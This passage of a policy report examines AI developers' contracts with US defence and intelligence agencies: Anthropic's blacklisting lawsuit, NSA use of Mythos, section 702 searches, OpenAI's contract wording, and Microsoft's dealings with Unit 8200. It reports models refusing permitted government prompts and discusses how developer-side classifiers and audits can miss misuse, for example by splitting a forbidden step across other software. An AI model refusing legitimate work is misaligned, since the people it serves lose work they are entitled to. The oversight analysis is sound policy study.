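The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. In its order, the court traced Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war.

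At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao returned to the unpredictability of AI. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, both judges upheld the designation in an opinion by Katsas. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

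Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. Her dissent concerned the 2018 Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition. That would support the majority, so its summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

The courts applied different statutes and also disagreed about what makes a supplier risky. Lin considered whether Anthropic would sabotage its product and found no reason to think it would. The majority in Washington thought a supplier's restrictions could be dangerous even if the supplier was honest.

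The majority's worry is partly justified, because a model can refuse a request without any signal from its developer, even though Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Such refusals are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, as the Pentagon already does, or to buy a different one, but a much weaker reason to label the developer a security risk because of its contract terms, particularly when those terms don't affect how the model behaves.

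On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply-chain risk.

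The full court may well agree to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 Act, while Lin's judgment blocks the order to contractors and the ban across the rest of the government.

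### The NSA kept using Mythos

While the Pentagon was defending the blacklist in court, one of its own agencies, the NSA, was using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would give selected organisations access to the model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive work. Curry reports that the NSA was among the first 40 or so. On 19 April, Axios revealed that the NSA was using Mythos and noted that the agency's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Amodei had discussed the model with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, on 17 April.

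Wiles then authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation, according to a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in May as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). One reason was that the agencies' classified networks did not have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT needed. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on those chips but could also run on the previous generation.

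The same story described a classified contract that would let the NSA keep its access. Officials said the contract did not include the words "any lawful use" and would contain an exception to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House hoped to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

In May the two sides were still "finalizing" this contract, and it is unclear whether they signed it. Later reports that the NSA was using Mythos do not show that they did, because Wiles had already allowed the agency to continue without a new agreement. The contract's wording is secret, so outsiders know about the exception for Americans only from unnamed officials.

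The June 2026 Financial Times report on Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA suggested that the agency's use of Mythos had widened. Curry writes that the NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive operations. Accounts of the report differ on how far this went. Tom's Hardware says the agency is using the model for such operations, while Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) describes its use in live missions as unconfirmed.

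In August, Antipov (2026) went further on a Russian security website, claiming in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* ("The US military thought it had got rid of Anthropic") that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. The article is weak evidence that the NSA targeted these particular countries, though they are the ones anybody would expect.

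By February, Anthropic's Pentagon terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, and its red lines did not mention foreign espionage. If the NSA uses Mythos to attack foreign networks, Anthropic has therefore not necessarily abandoned any principle it defended that month.

However, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that some of the agency could no longer use the latest version of Mythos. A separate export-control order had also led Anthropic to suspend its top models that month. By 27 June the government had allowed the company to restore Mythos to selected organisations, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

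### Who had the bargaining power?

Anthropic's main advantage was the quality of its models. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in March that rivals might need months to come close to Claude's usefulness in warfare. An administration official told Axios in April that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and every agency except the Pentagon wanted to. The official cited as an example the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has little interest in autonomous weapons.

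The advantage was real but may not last. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to prepare data centres for the newer chips, though Congress had not yet granted the money in May. Once the agencies have those chips, it will matter less that Mythos can run on older ones. The Pentagon also found other suppliers within months, and its deals in May gave it the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected.

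The government could do far more damage than cancelling one contract would. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. The order to military contractors was especially threatening because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might have dropped Claude altogether to keep that work. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

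Lin's first ruling came almost four weeks after Trump's announcement. Anthropic was large enough to wait and to fight in two courts, but a start-up with a few big customers might have given in before any judge could help it. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, refusing becomes even riskier.

The Pentagon and the NSA wanted similar technology from Anthropic, but they reportedly reached different positions because its limit restricted them to different degrees. Pentagon officials wanted as much flexibility as possible. The NSA and CIA already face tight legal restrictions on collecting intelligence about Americans, so they were comfortable with the companies' limits, officials told the Times, whose reporting The Philadelphia Inquirer used. Anthropic seems to have secured its limit with the customer that had the least use for the activity it prohibited.

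Anthropic's case does not show that a developer can make a spy agency accept any limit it chooses. A ban on breaking into friendly governments' computers would be a much better test, because the NSA may actually want to do that, but Anthropic's red lines included nothing similar.

Anthropic's refusal may still have affected other companies. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement does not cover the NSA, and intelligence officials hoped that Anthropic's contract would lead to a similar one with OpenAI. If that happened, Anthropic's refusal would have improved the terms for OpenAI, which had already accepted "any lawful use" from the military. This would partly answer the argument that refusing makes no difference because someone else will supply the agency. But it depends on a contract that, as far as the public knows, may never have been finalized.

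## Can a ban on domestic surveillance hold if foreign spying is allowed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to some foreign intelligence work for the American military while forbidding mass surveillance of Americans. Such a ban depends on agencies keeping foreign intelligence apart from information about Americans, but the two are often mixed. American agencies collect huge numbers of foreigners' messages, including many to or from Americans, and officials may search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. A ban can still rule out some uses, such as profiling Americans from purchased data, but it will do little good unless somebody can tell when an agency breaks it.

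### Project SHAMROCK

The American government has asked companies for this kind of help before. In August 1945 the Army's codebreaking service asked three telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, for copies of international telegrams, mainly to read foreign governments' coded messages. The companies worried that this was illegal, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that the Truman administration would not prosecute them. The NSA inherited the programme, known as Project SHAMROCK, after the agency was created in 1952, and ran it until 1975.

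At first, staff sorted the telegrams by hand. In the 1960s some telegrams began to arrive on magnetic tape, and a computer could pick out every one that mentioned a name on a list. The NSA's lists came to include American civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War, because the FBI and other agencies wanted to know whether foreigners were influencing them. By the programme's last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Senate committee that exposed SHAMROCK, chaired by Frank Church, called it "probably the largest governmental interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken".

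The telegraph companies had agreed to help with foreign intelligence, but nothing in the arrangement stopped the agency from using the same telegrams against Americans once magnetic tape made them easy to sort. An AI developer supplies the sorting tool rather than the telegrams, and its product could sort far larger collections.

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve wiretaps for national security.

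### How foreign collection takes in Americans

Under FISA's original rules, the government has to show the court probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, requires no individual court order. It lets an agency make American phone and internet companies hand over a person's communications if the agency reasonably believes the person is a foreigner outside the United States and expects to obtain foreign intelligence. The court approves the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures once a year, but not the individual targets.

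When a target writes to an American, the agency gets the American's messages too. Officials call this incidental collection. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, stresses in a fact sheet that agencies capture information on an American only if a target is talking to or about that person. With about 350,000 targets, agencies probably still capture information on a great many Americans.

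Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence agencies' collection abroad. This collection needs no court approval, and it too brings in Americans' messages incidentally. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quotes Techdirt founder Mike Masnick, who cited the order as proof that OpenAI's agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance".

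Agencies can also buy data about Americans, which requires no foreign target. In April, a senator said that FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data (Congressional Record, 2026). The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, had bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the government wants to use AI on both purchased data and section 702 data.

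### Searching for Americans by name

An agency may search its section 702 collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. NSA lawyers approve in advance the terms the agency uses to search the content of messages. FBI staff must write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.

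ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives these figures:

| Section 702 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata (such as who contacted whom) for Americans | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
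| Search terms for Americans: FBI, year to November | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

In a floor speech reproduced on govinfo, a senator said there were more than 23,000 "warrantless searches of Americans' private phone calls, texts, and emails" in 2025. The senator seems to have added the last three rows. The total overstates how many searches were of private communications, because more than a third were searches of metadata rather than of anything people wrote or said. It also understates the overall number of searches, because the agencies count an email address once however many times they search for it.

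In 2025, the FBI used 786 of its search terms primarily to protect the American it was searching for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. Another 3,934 terms concerned someone it was investigating.

The counts also leave out some searches. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool for section 702 data that let staff choose someone in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI had not counted these uses as searches for Americans, recorded reasons for them or obtained the required approvals. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025.

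On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected, in a classified ruling, to similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the judge considered it a search for an American when an agency narrowed a foreign target's messages to those involving that American. The government had held that filters did not count as searches, according to a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. It has since appealed, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports, also citing the Times.

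A 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review significant rulings like this one for release. In *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, Baratta (2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) complained in late October that the ruling was still secret. A developer therefore can't read the most recent ruling on what counts as a search for an American.

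Supporters of these searches argue that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the searches to the FBI looking at a tax return that the tax authority already has, and counts four surveillance court decisions in the government's favour. The comparison is imperfect, since taxpayers know they have sent the government a return.

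In January 2025, a federal court in New York disagreed with the surveillance court. It held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires officials to get a warrant before searching the collection for information about an American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The ACLU (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case in April 2026.

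### Congress lets section 702 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, and Republican leaders in the House also tried to pass a five-year extension. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports that both votes failed, and Congress extended the law only to 30 April. Michigan Public (2026) attributes the defeats to Republicans who wanted more privacy protection.

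On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required written statements from the FBI for searches about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and the next day Congress passed another short extension. The law lapsed on 12 June.

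Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire and companies must still comply with them. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

In November, senior intelligence and justice officials asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected and asked for a warrant requirement. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Himes and Senator Mark Warner among the Democrats pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress meets. By 18 November, nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include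 the renewal.

If Congress adds a warrant requirement, a contract that permits any lawful use will automatically bar analysts from searching for an American without a warrant. If Congress does nothing, the government will eventually need individual court orders for collection that section 702 now covers. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill any gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president issued one, the contract would allow whatever the order lawfully allowed, and a president can change an executive order without Congress.

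### OpenAI's agreement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after signing it, and announced additional wording on 2 March. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes criticism from staff and cancellations by customers between the two announcements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the first one. Outsiders can judge only the wording that OpenAI chose to publish.

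The February text lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight procedures. The government considers it lawful to search section 702 data for an American without a warrant, and to buy location data. "Operational requirements" is a strange limit on surveillance, because a military need is usually a reason to do more of it.

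For intelligence work, the same text forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost no government surveillance is unconstrained. A search that needs a written justification and a lawyer's approval is constrained, even if the lawyer approves every request. The Pentagon might also argue that information a broker sells openly isn't "private".

The ban applies "as consistent with these authorities", which include the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, so it seems to forbid little that wasn't already illegal. The text also requires "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", but a search for an American in section 702 data normally has one.

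OpenAI's March amendment is a clear improvement. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with commercially acquired data. Under this wording, a military unit could not buy a city's phone-location records and have a model list the Americans who attended a protest, even where the law would allow it. The amendment thus addresses the example Anthropic's Dario Amodei used when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

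The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" worry critics most. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that these words let the department carry on and later say it did not mean to. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Edward Snowden's documents soon showed that the agency collected Americans' data in vast quantities. Officials can call such collection incidental even when they are certain it will happen.

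Still, a contract needs a word like "intentionally". Without one, the Pentagon would break the agreement whenever an unexpected American appeared in a foreign file, and no intelligence customer could accept that. Better wording would define when an incidental find becomes a deliberate search, for example when an analyst asks a second question about the American.

The published text doesn't define "surveillance" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to building a dossier on a citizen from government and commercial databases. Carson is not neutral, since he helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the wording does leave the gap he describes. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover a dossier that an analyst keeps up to date, but they are a worse fit for a single request for everything known about a person.

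"U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens, permanent residents and a small group of non-citizen nationals, mainly from American Samoa. It leaves out foreign students, temporary workers and tourists, even when they are in the United States. Monitoring a Chinese student in Boston is domestic surveillance in the ordinary sense, but no clause OpenAI has published forbids it. The clause protecting U.S. persons also doesn't cover foreigners abroad, whose privacy rights under international law are disputed.

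### The NSA and the military

The exclusion of the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies may be weaker than it sounds. OpenAI announced in March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion, but the quoted wording of the amendment does not include it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract rather than in a tweet. Carson doubted that the contract contained one, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis during the war with Iran.

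OpenAI may not intend the exclusion to be permanent. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

OpenAI's staff have also described the exclusion in two ways. The March announcement refers to particular agencies, but Mulligan told Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that the contract does not cover work under Title 50 of the US Code, Nolan reports. Title 50 generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action, while Title 10 governs the armed forces. The DIA works under both, so it could use OpenAI's models to support troops if the exclusion applies to Title 50 work, but could not use them at all if it applies to agencies.

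The two kinds of work can look the same in practice, since both can involve tracking patterns in data about foreigners. Intelligence officers at a military command might use OpenAI's models to study the same people as the NSA does. They might also receive the NSA's reports, and the published exclusion covers who uses the model but doesn't mention where the data came from. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that excluding Title 50 work would narrow what the Pentagon can do with the models but would not "solve the problem" of commercial data. He said this before OpenAI announced the amendment, which does address purchased data.

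OpenAI argues that critics read the contract too narrowly. It says it told the Pentagon about its concerns, the Pentagon replied that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and the contract made this explicit. OpenAI also relies on its own technical controls and staff. This defence would be more convincing if OpenAI and the Pentagon clearly meant the same thing by "mass domestic surveillance". Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, but Wyden, who has investigated the practice, says the Pentagon has done this for years.

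OpenAI also writes that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later weakening of the law would not weaken the contract's limits. The published wording supports this for autonomous weapons, where it gives the date of a Pentagon directive. For surveillance, it mentions "applicable DoD directives" with no date, and the years in the statutes' names are only the years Congress passed them. Jain saw nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from changing its policies, though the full contract may contain a clause that would.

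Brown backed the revised terms but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, The Decoder reports. He wants legislators to close the gaps before intelligence agencies get access.

### One email from Istanbul

Suppose the NSA signs a new agreement with OpenAI on the terms published in March. Suppose also that an NSA analyst believes Emre, a shipping broker in Istanbul, arranges deliveries of missile parts. The analyst records why Emre's email address should yield foreign intelligence, and the agency orders his American email provider to hand over his messages. In one, Emre offers his cousin Leyla, an American citizen in Ohio, a loan for her cancer treatment.

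The ban does not apply to this collection, because Emre is a foreigner abroad. It probably would not apply even if a model had recommended him as a target. If the agency had chosen Emre in order to read Leyla's mail, it would be breaking both the contract and section 702, which forbids targeting a foreigner to reach a particular American.

The email then goes into the NSA's database with Leyla's name still in it. The FBI gets a copy only if Emre is relevant to one of its open full national security investigations, which is true of about 3% of targets. If the NSA has a model translate and label everything that arrives, the model will process details of Leyla's illness before anyone asks about her. The NSA would say it intended only to translate Emre's mail, and under the March wording that answer would probably be good enough.

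Some months later, an analyst suspects that Leyla is moving money for Emre. With a lawyer's approval, the analyst searches for her email address and has the model summarise the results. If any search should fall under the ban, this one should, because the analyst has deliberately picked out an American and is reading her messages. But the government would call this a lawful search for foreign intelligence, and the contract doesn't define "domestic surveillance", so it doesn't settle whether the ban applies. A ban on *mass* surveillance, such as Anthropic's, almost certainly would not cover a search for one woman.

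Now suppose the analyst never types Leyla's name, and instead asks the model who in Emre's circle might be helping him. The model goes through thousands of messages and returns a page about Leyla's debts, her illness and the loan. Existing rules depend on search terms, which officials can approve, count and audit. Here the analyst used no search term for Leyla. The surveillance court's reported reasoning would probably cover a follow-up request for all of Emre's messages with her. It is much less clear that it covers the first question, which did not single her out.

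An AI agent that chooses its own steps would complicate matters further. Given the same question, it might look Leyla up in a database of purchased phone locations without being told to. It could then be disputed whether anyone had deliberately tracked her. A contract could prevent that dispute by treating whatever the model does as the agency's deliberate act.

If the NSA reports what it has found, it normally replaces Leyla's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Officials who receive the report can ask for the name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in response to such requests in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, though ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers. A model could help here by finding and masking names that an analyst had missed.

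### Who would notice a breach?

Leyla would not notice, because nobody would tell her about the search. Her email provider knows only that the government asked for Emre's messages. Only the developer, the agency and the agency's official overseers could notice.

A developer sees least when the agency runs the model on its own classified network. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could neither monitor nor access its models once the Pentagon had installed them. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although he said that a human makes the final decision. If Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether Claude was involved in such a notorious strike, the company would have no chance of noticing a search for Leyla.

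OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company keeps control of its "safety stack", the software that checks and limits how people use the models. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits, partly by running classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. It criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and Lin's findings suggest the criticism is fair in the case of Anthropic's Pentagon terms.

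But a classifier can examine only the text it receives. It might detect a request to profile 10,000 people with Ohio phone numbers, but it couldn't determine whether Leyla is a citizen, how the agency obtained her email or whether a lawyer approved the search. Even the agencies often don't know whether someone is a U.S. person, so their staff follow rules about what to presume. An agency could also do the forbidden step in other software, for example by collecting Leyla's messages first and then asking the model to summarize "the attached file".

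False alarms are another problem, because Americans appear constantly in legitimate foreign intelligence. Suppose an agency sends a model a million requests a month, and 100 of them break the ban. A classifier that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and someone with a security clearance would have to check every alarm.

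OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon, and the cleared safety researchers it plans to keep "in the loop", can ask what a request is for, which a classifier cannot do. Secrecy law would stop them from describing a violation to the public or to colleagues without clearance, so a developer needs to agree in advance on whom its staff may tell. The Intercept's Pentagon source doubted that even a general could safely report a violation to Hegseth's department, and a young company engineer may find it harder still.

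An audit right would let the developer, or someone both sides trust, inspect a sample of the agency's records. The extracts OpenAI published do not contain one, and the government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. An audit also depends on the records, as the case of the FBI's filtering tool shows. Justice Department overseers had legal authority and security clearances but could not audit searches that the FBI's system had never logged. Nextgov/FCW reports that even afterwards the government lacked enough records to determine whether the searches had followed the rules. For a language model, useful records would include the full request, the files the model opened and any searches it ran on its own.

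Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, can demand secret documents that no developer could see. The 2024 law requires the Justice Department's inspector general to report on the FBI's searches. But inspectors general have been less independent since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025. They also mainly check whether officials obeyed the law and used public money properly. If an analyst broke OpenAI's March clause by lawfully buying Leyla's location data, an inspector general might consider it a contract dispute and leave it to the company.

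Unlike an inspector general, the surveillance court can restrict or end a programme. It hears about violations of the procedures it has approved, but it has no role in enforcing a developer's contract.

OpenAI writes that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated it, though it does not expect that to happen. Cloud hosting makes this threat more credible because OpenAI could withdraw the service, while Anthropic had no way to switch off a model on the Pentagon's own network. But OpenAI would first have to show a breach, probably with classified evidence, and persuade a court to accept its reading of "deliberate". It would also have to consider that the government blacklisted Anthropic over a disagreement about terms. The published extracts mention no milder remedy, such as suspending one unit's access during an investigation, and few companies would give up a contract worth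 up to $200 million over one doubtful search for a woman in Ohio.

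## How should the agencies of allied states be treated?

Suppose the NSA passes what it has learned about Leyla, the hypothetical woman in Ohio, to an agency in Britain or Israel. OpenAI's ban on surveillance of Americans applies only to the Pentagon, so the foreign agency can do whatever its own law allows. That agency may also be an OpenAI customer, on different terms.

A developer can learn little from an alliance about how a particular agency treats the people it watches, or who can stop it from mistreating them. Even so, developers often decide by country which foreign agencies to serve, and treat allies as safe.

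### What counts as an ally

The word "ally" covers several kinds of relationship. NATO's 32 members, which include Hungary and Turkey as well as Britain and Canada, have promised to defend one another. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, although the United States suspended its defence obligations to it in 1986. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but American law classes it as a "major non-NATO ally" and the two countries' agencies work closely together.

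Allied states have spied on each other, including on heads of government. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. President Obama then promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, but the promise did not cover their ministers and officials. German parliamentary overseers later found that Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND, had targeted the governments of EU and NATO partners.

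Sometimes one ally helps another to spy on a third. The Danish broadcaster DR reported in 2021 that the NSA had used its access to Danish internet cables to spy on senior politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. Denmark had granted that access as a partner. A developer that supplied a model to the Danish service for counterterrorism could have ended up helping with that operation.

Oversight varies widely among allied agencies. Since 2022, a council of judges has had to approve much of the surveillance that Germany's BND conducts on foreigners abroad, because the country's constitutional court ruled that they too have a right to privacy. Palestinians in the West Bank have no comparable protection from Israel's Unit 8200. In 2014, 43 of the unit's reservists refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians, writing that it did not distinguish between people who were involved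 in violence and people who were not.

### What allies pass on

An agency that receives intelligence from a partner must normally ask that partner before giving it to anyone else. This rule protects the supplying agency's secrets, but it gives much less protection to the people described in the files and none to an AI developer, which is not a party to the exchange.

A document that Edward Snowden leaked and the Guardian published in 2013 set out the terms on which the NSA gave Israel's Unit 8200 raw intercepts without first removing information about Americans. Israel agreed to destroy messages to or from American officials, but could keep files identifying other Americans for up to a year. The agreement was not legally binding. So even if an American developer's contract with the NSA banned domestic surveillance, a foreign agency could still run a model over Americans' messages.

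Technical failures can also expose citizens. Canada disclosed in 2016 that its signals intelligence agency had stopped sharing some metadata with its Five Eyes partners because its software had not properly hidden Canadians' details. A person had to discover the fault, and by then the partners already had the data.

The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, shows the danger of sharing conclusions. In 2002 American officials detained him in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found that police in Canada had wrongly described him to American agencies as an Islamic extremist, and that the Americans had very likely relied on this description. A language model could easily make the same kind of mistake when summarising a man's acquaintances. If an analyst copies the summary into a report, a foreign reader may not know that a model wrote it or which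 messages the model used.

Agencies sometimes restrict what they share with allies. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. The following month, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed US strikes on the boats were illegal. The US secretary of state disputed the report.

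A developer cannot realistically approve every report that leaves an agency. But it could require the customer to label AI-generated conclusions, keep the sources attached and prevent allied agencies from using the model directly. It could also ask, before signing a contract, which foreign services will routinely receive the results.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a supplier withdrawing help from an allied agency involves cloud storage more than AI models. In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

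Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions, but the army's servers were too small. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

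By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit's stored data had been used to help plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and was often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that soldiers who lacked a good reason to arrest someone could search the data for an excuse.

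How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The company said it had been unaware of the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The leaked documents record daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit's. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's Israeli executives could easily have guessed what the unit was storing, because the unit had told them it needed more space for audio files.

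Microsoft's own checks had missed it. In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Fortune noted that Microsoft neither named the firm nor released its report. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. But the calls were on Microsoft's servers, so this limit does not explain the failure.

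The Guardian's story prompted a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined Microsoft's financial records, emails and internal documents but did not open the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September 2025 that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

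Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files is reasonable, since few companies would rent storage from a provider that did. But because of it, Microsoft relied on leaks to enforce its rule against mass surveillance. An AI developer that makes the same promise to an agency will have the same difficulty, even if the agency uses the developer's cloud.

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued to work with the Israeli military. Amnesty International welcomed the decision but pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) publicised a letter from several rights groups asking Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses.

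Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, lists software, professional services, Azure and AI services "including language translation" among what the company still provides. Microsoft also helps protect Israeli networks. That work is easy to separate from listening to Palestinians' calls, but translation is not, because the Israeli army also uses it to read intercepts.

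#### What happened afterwards

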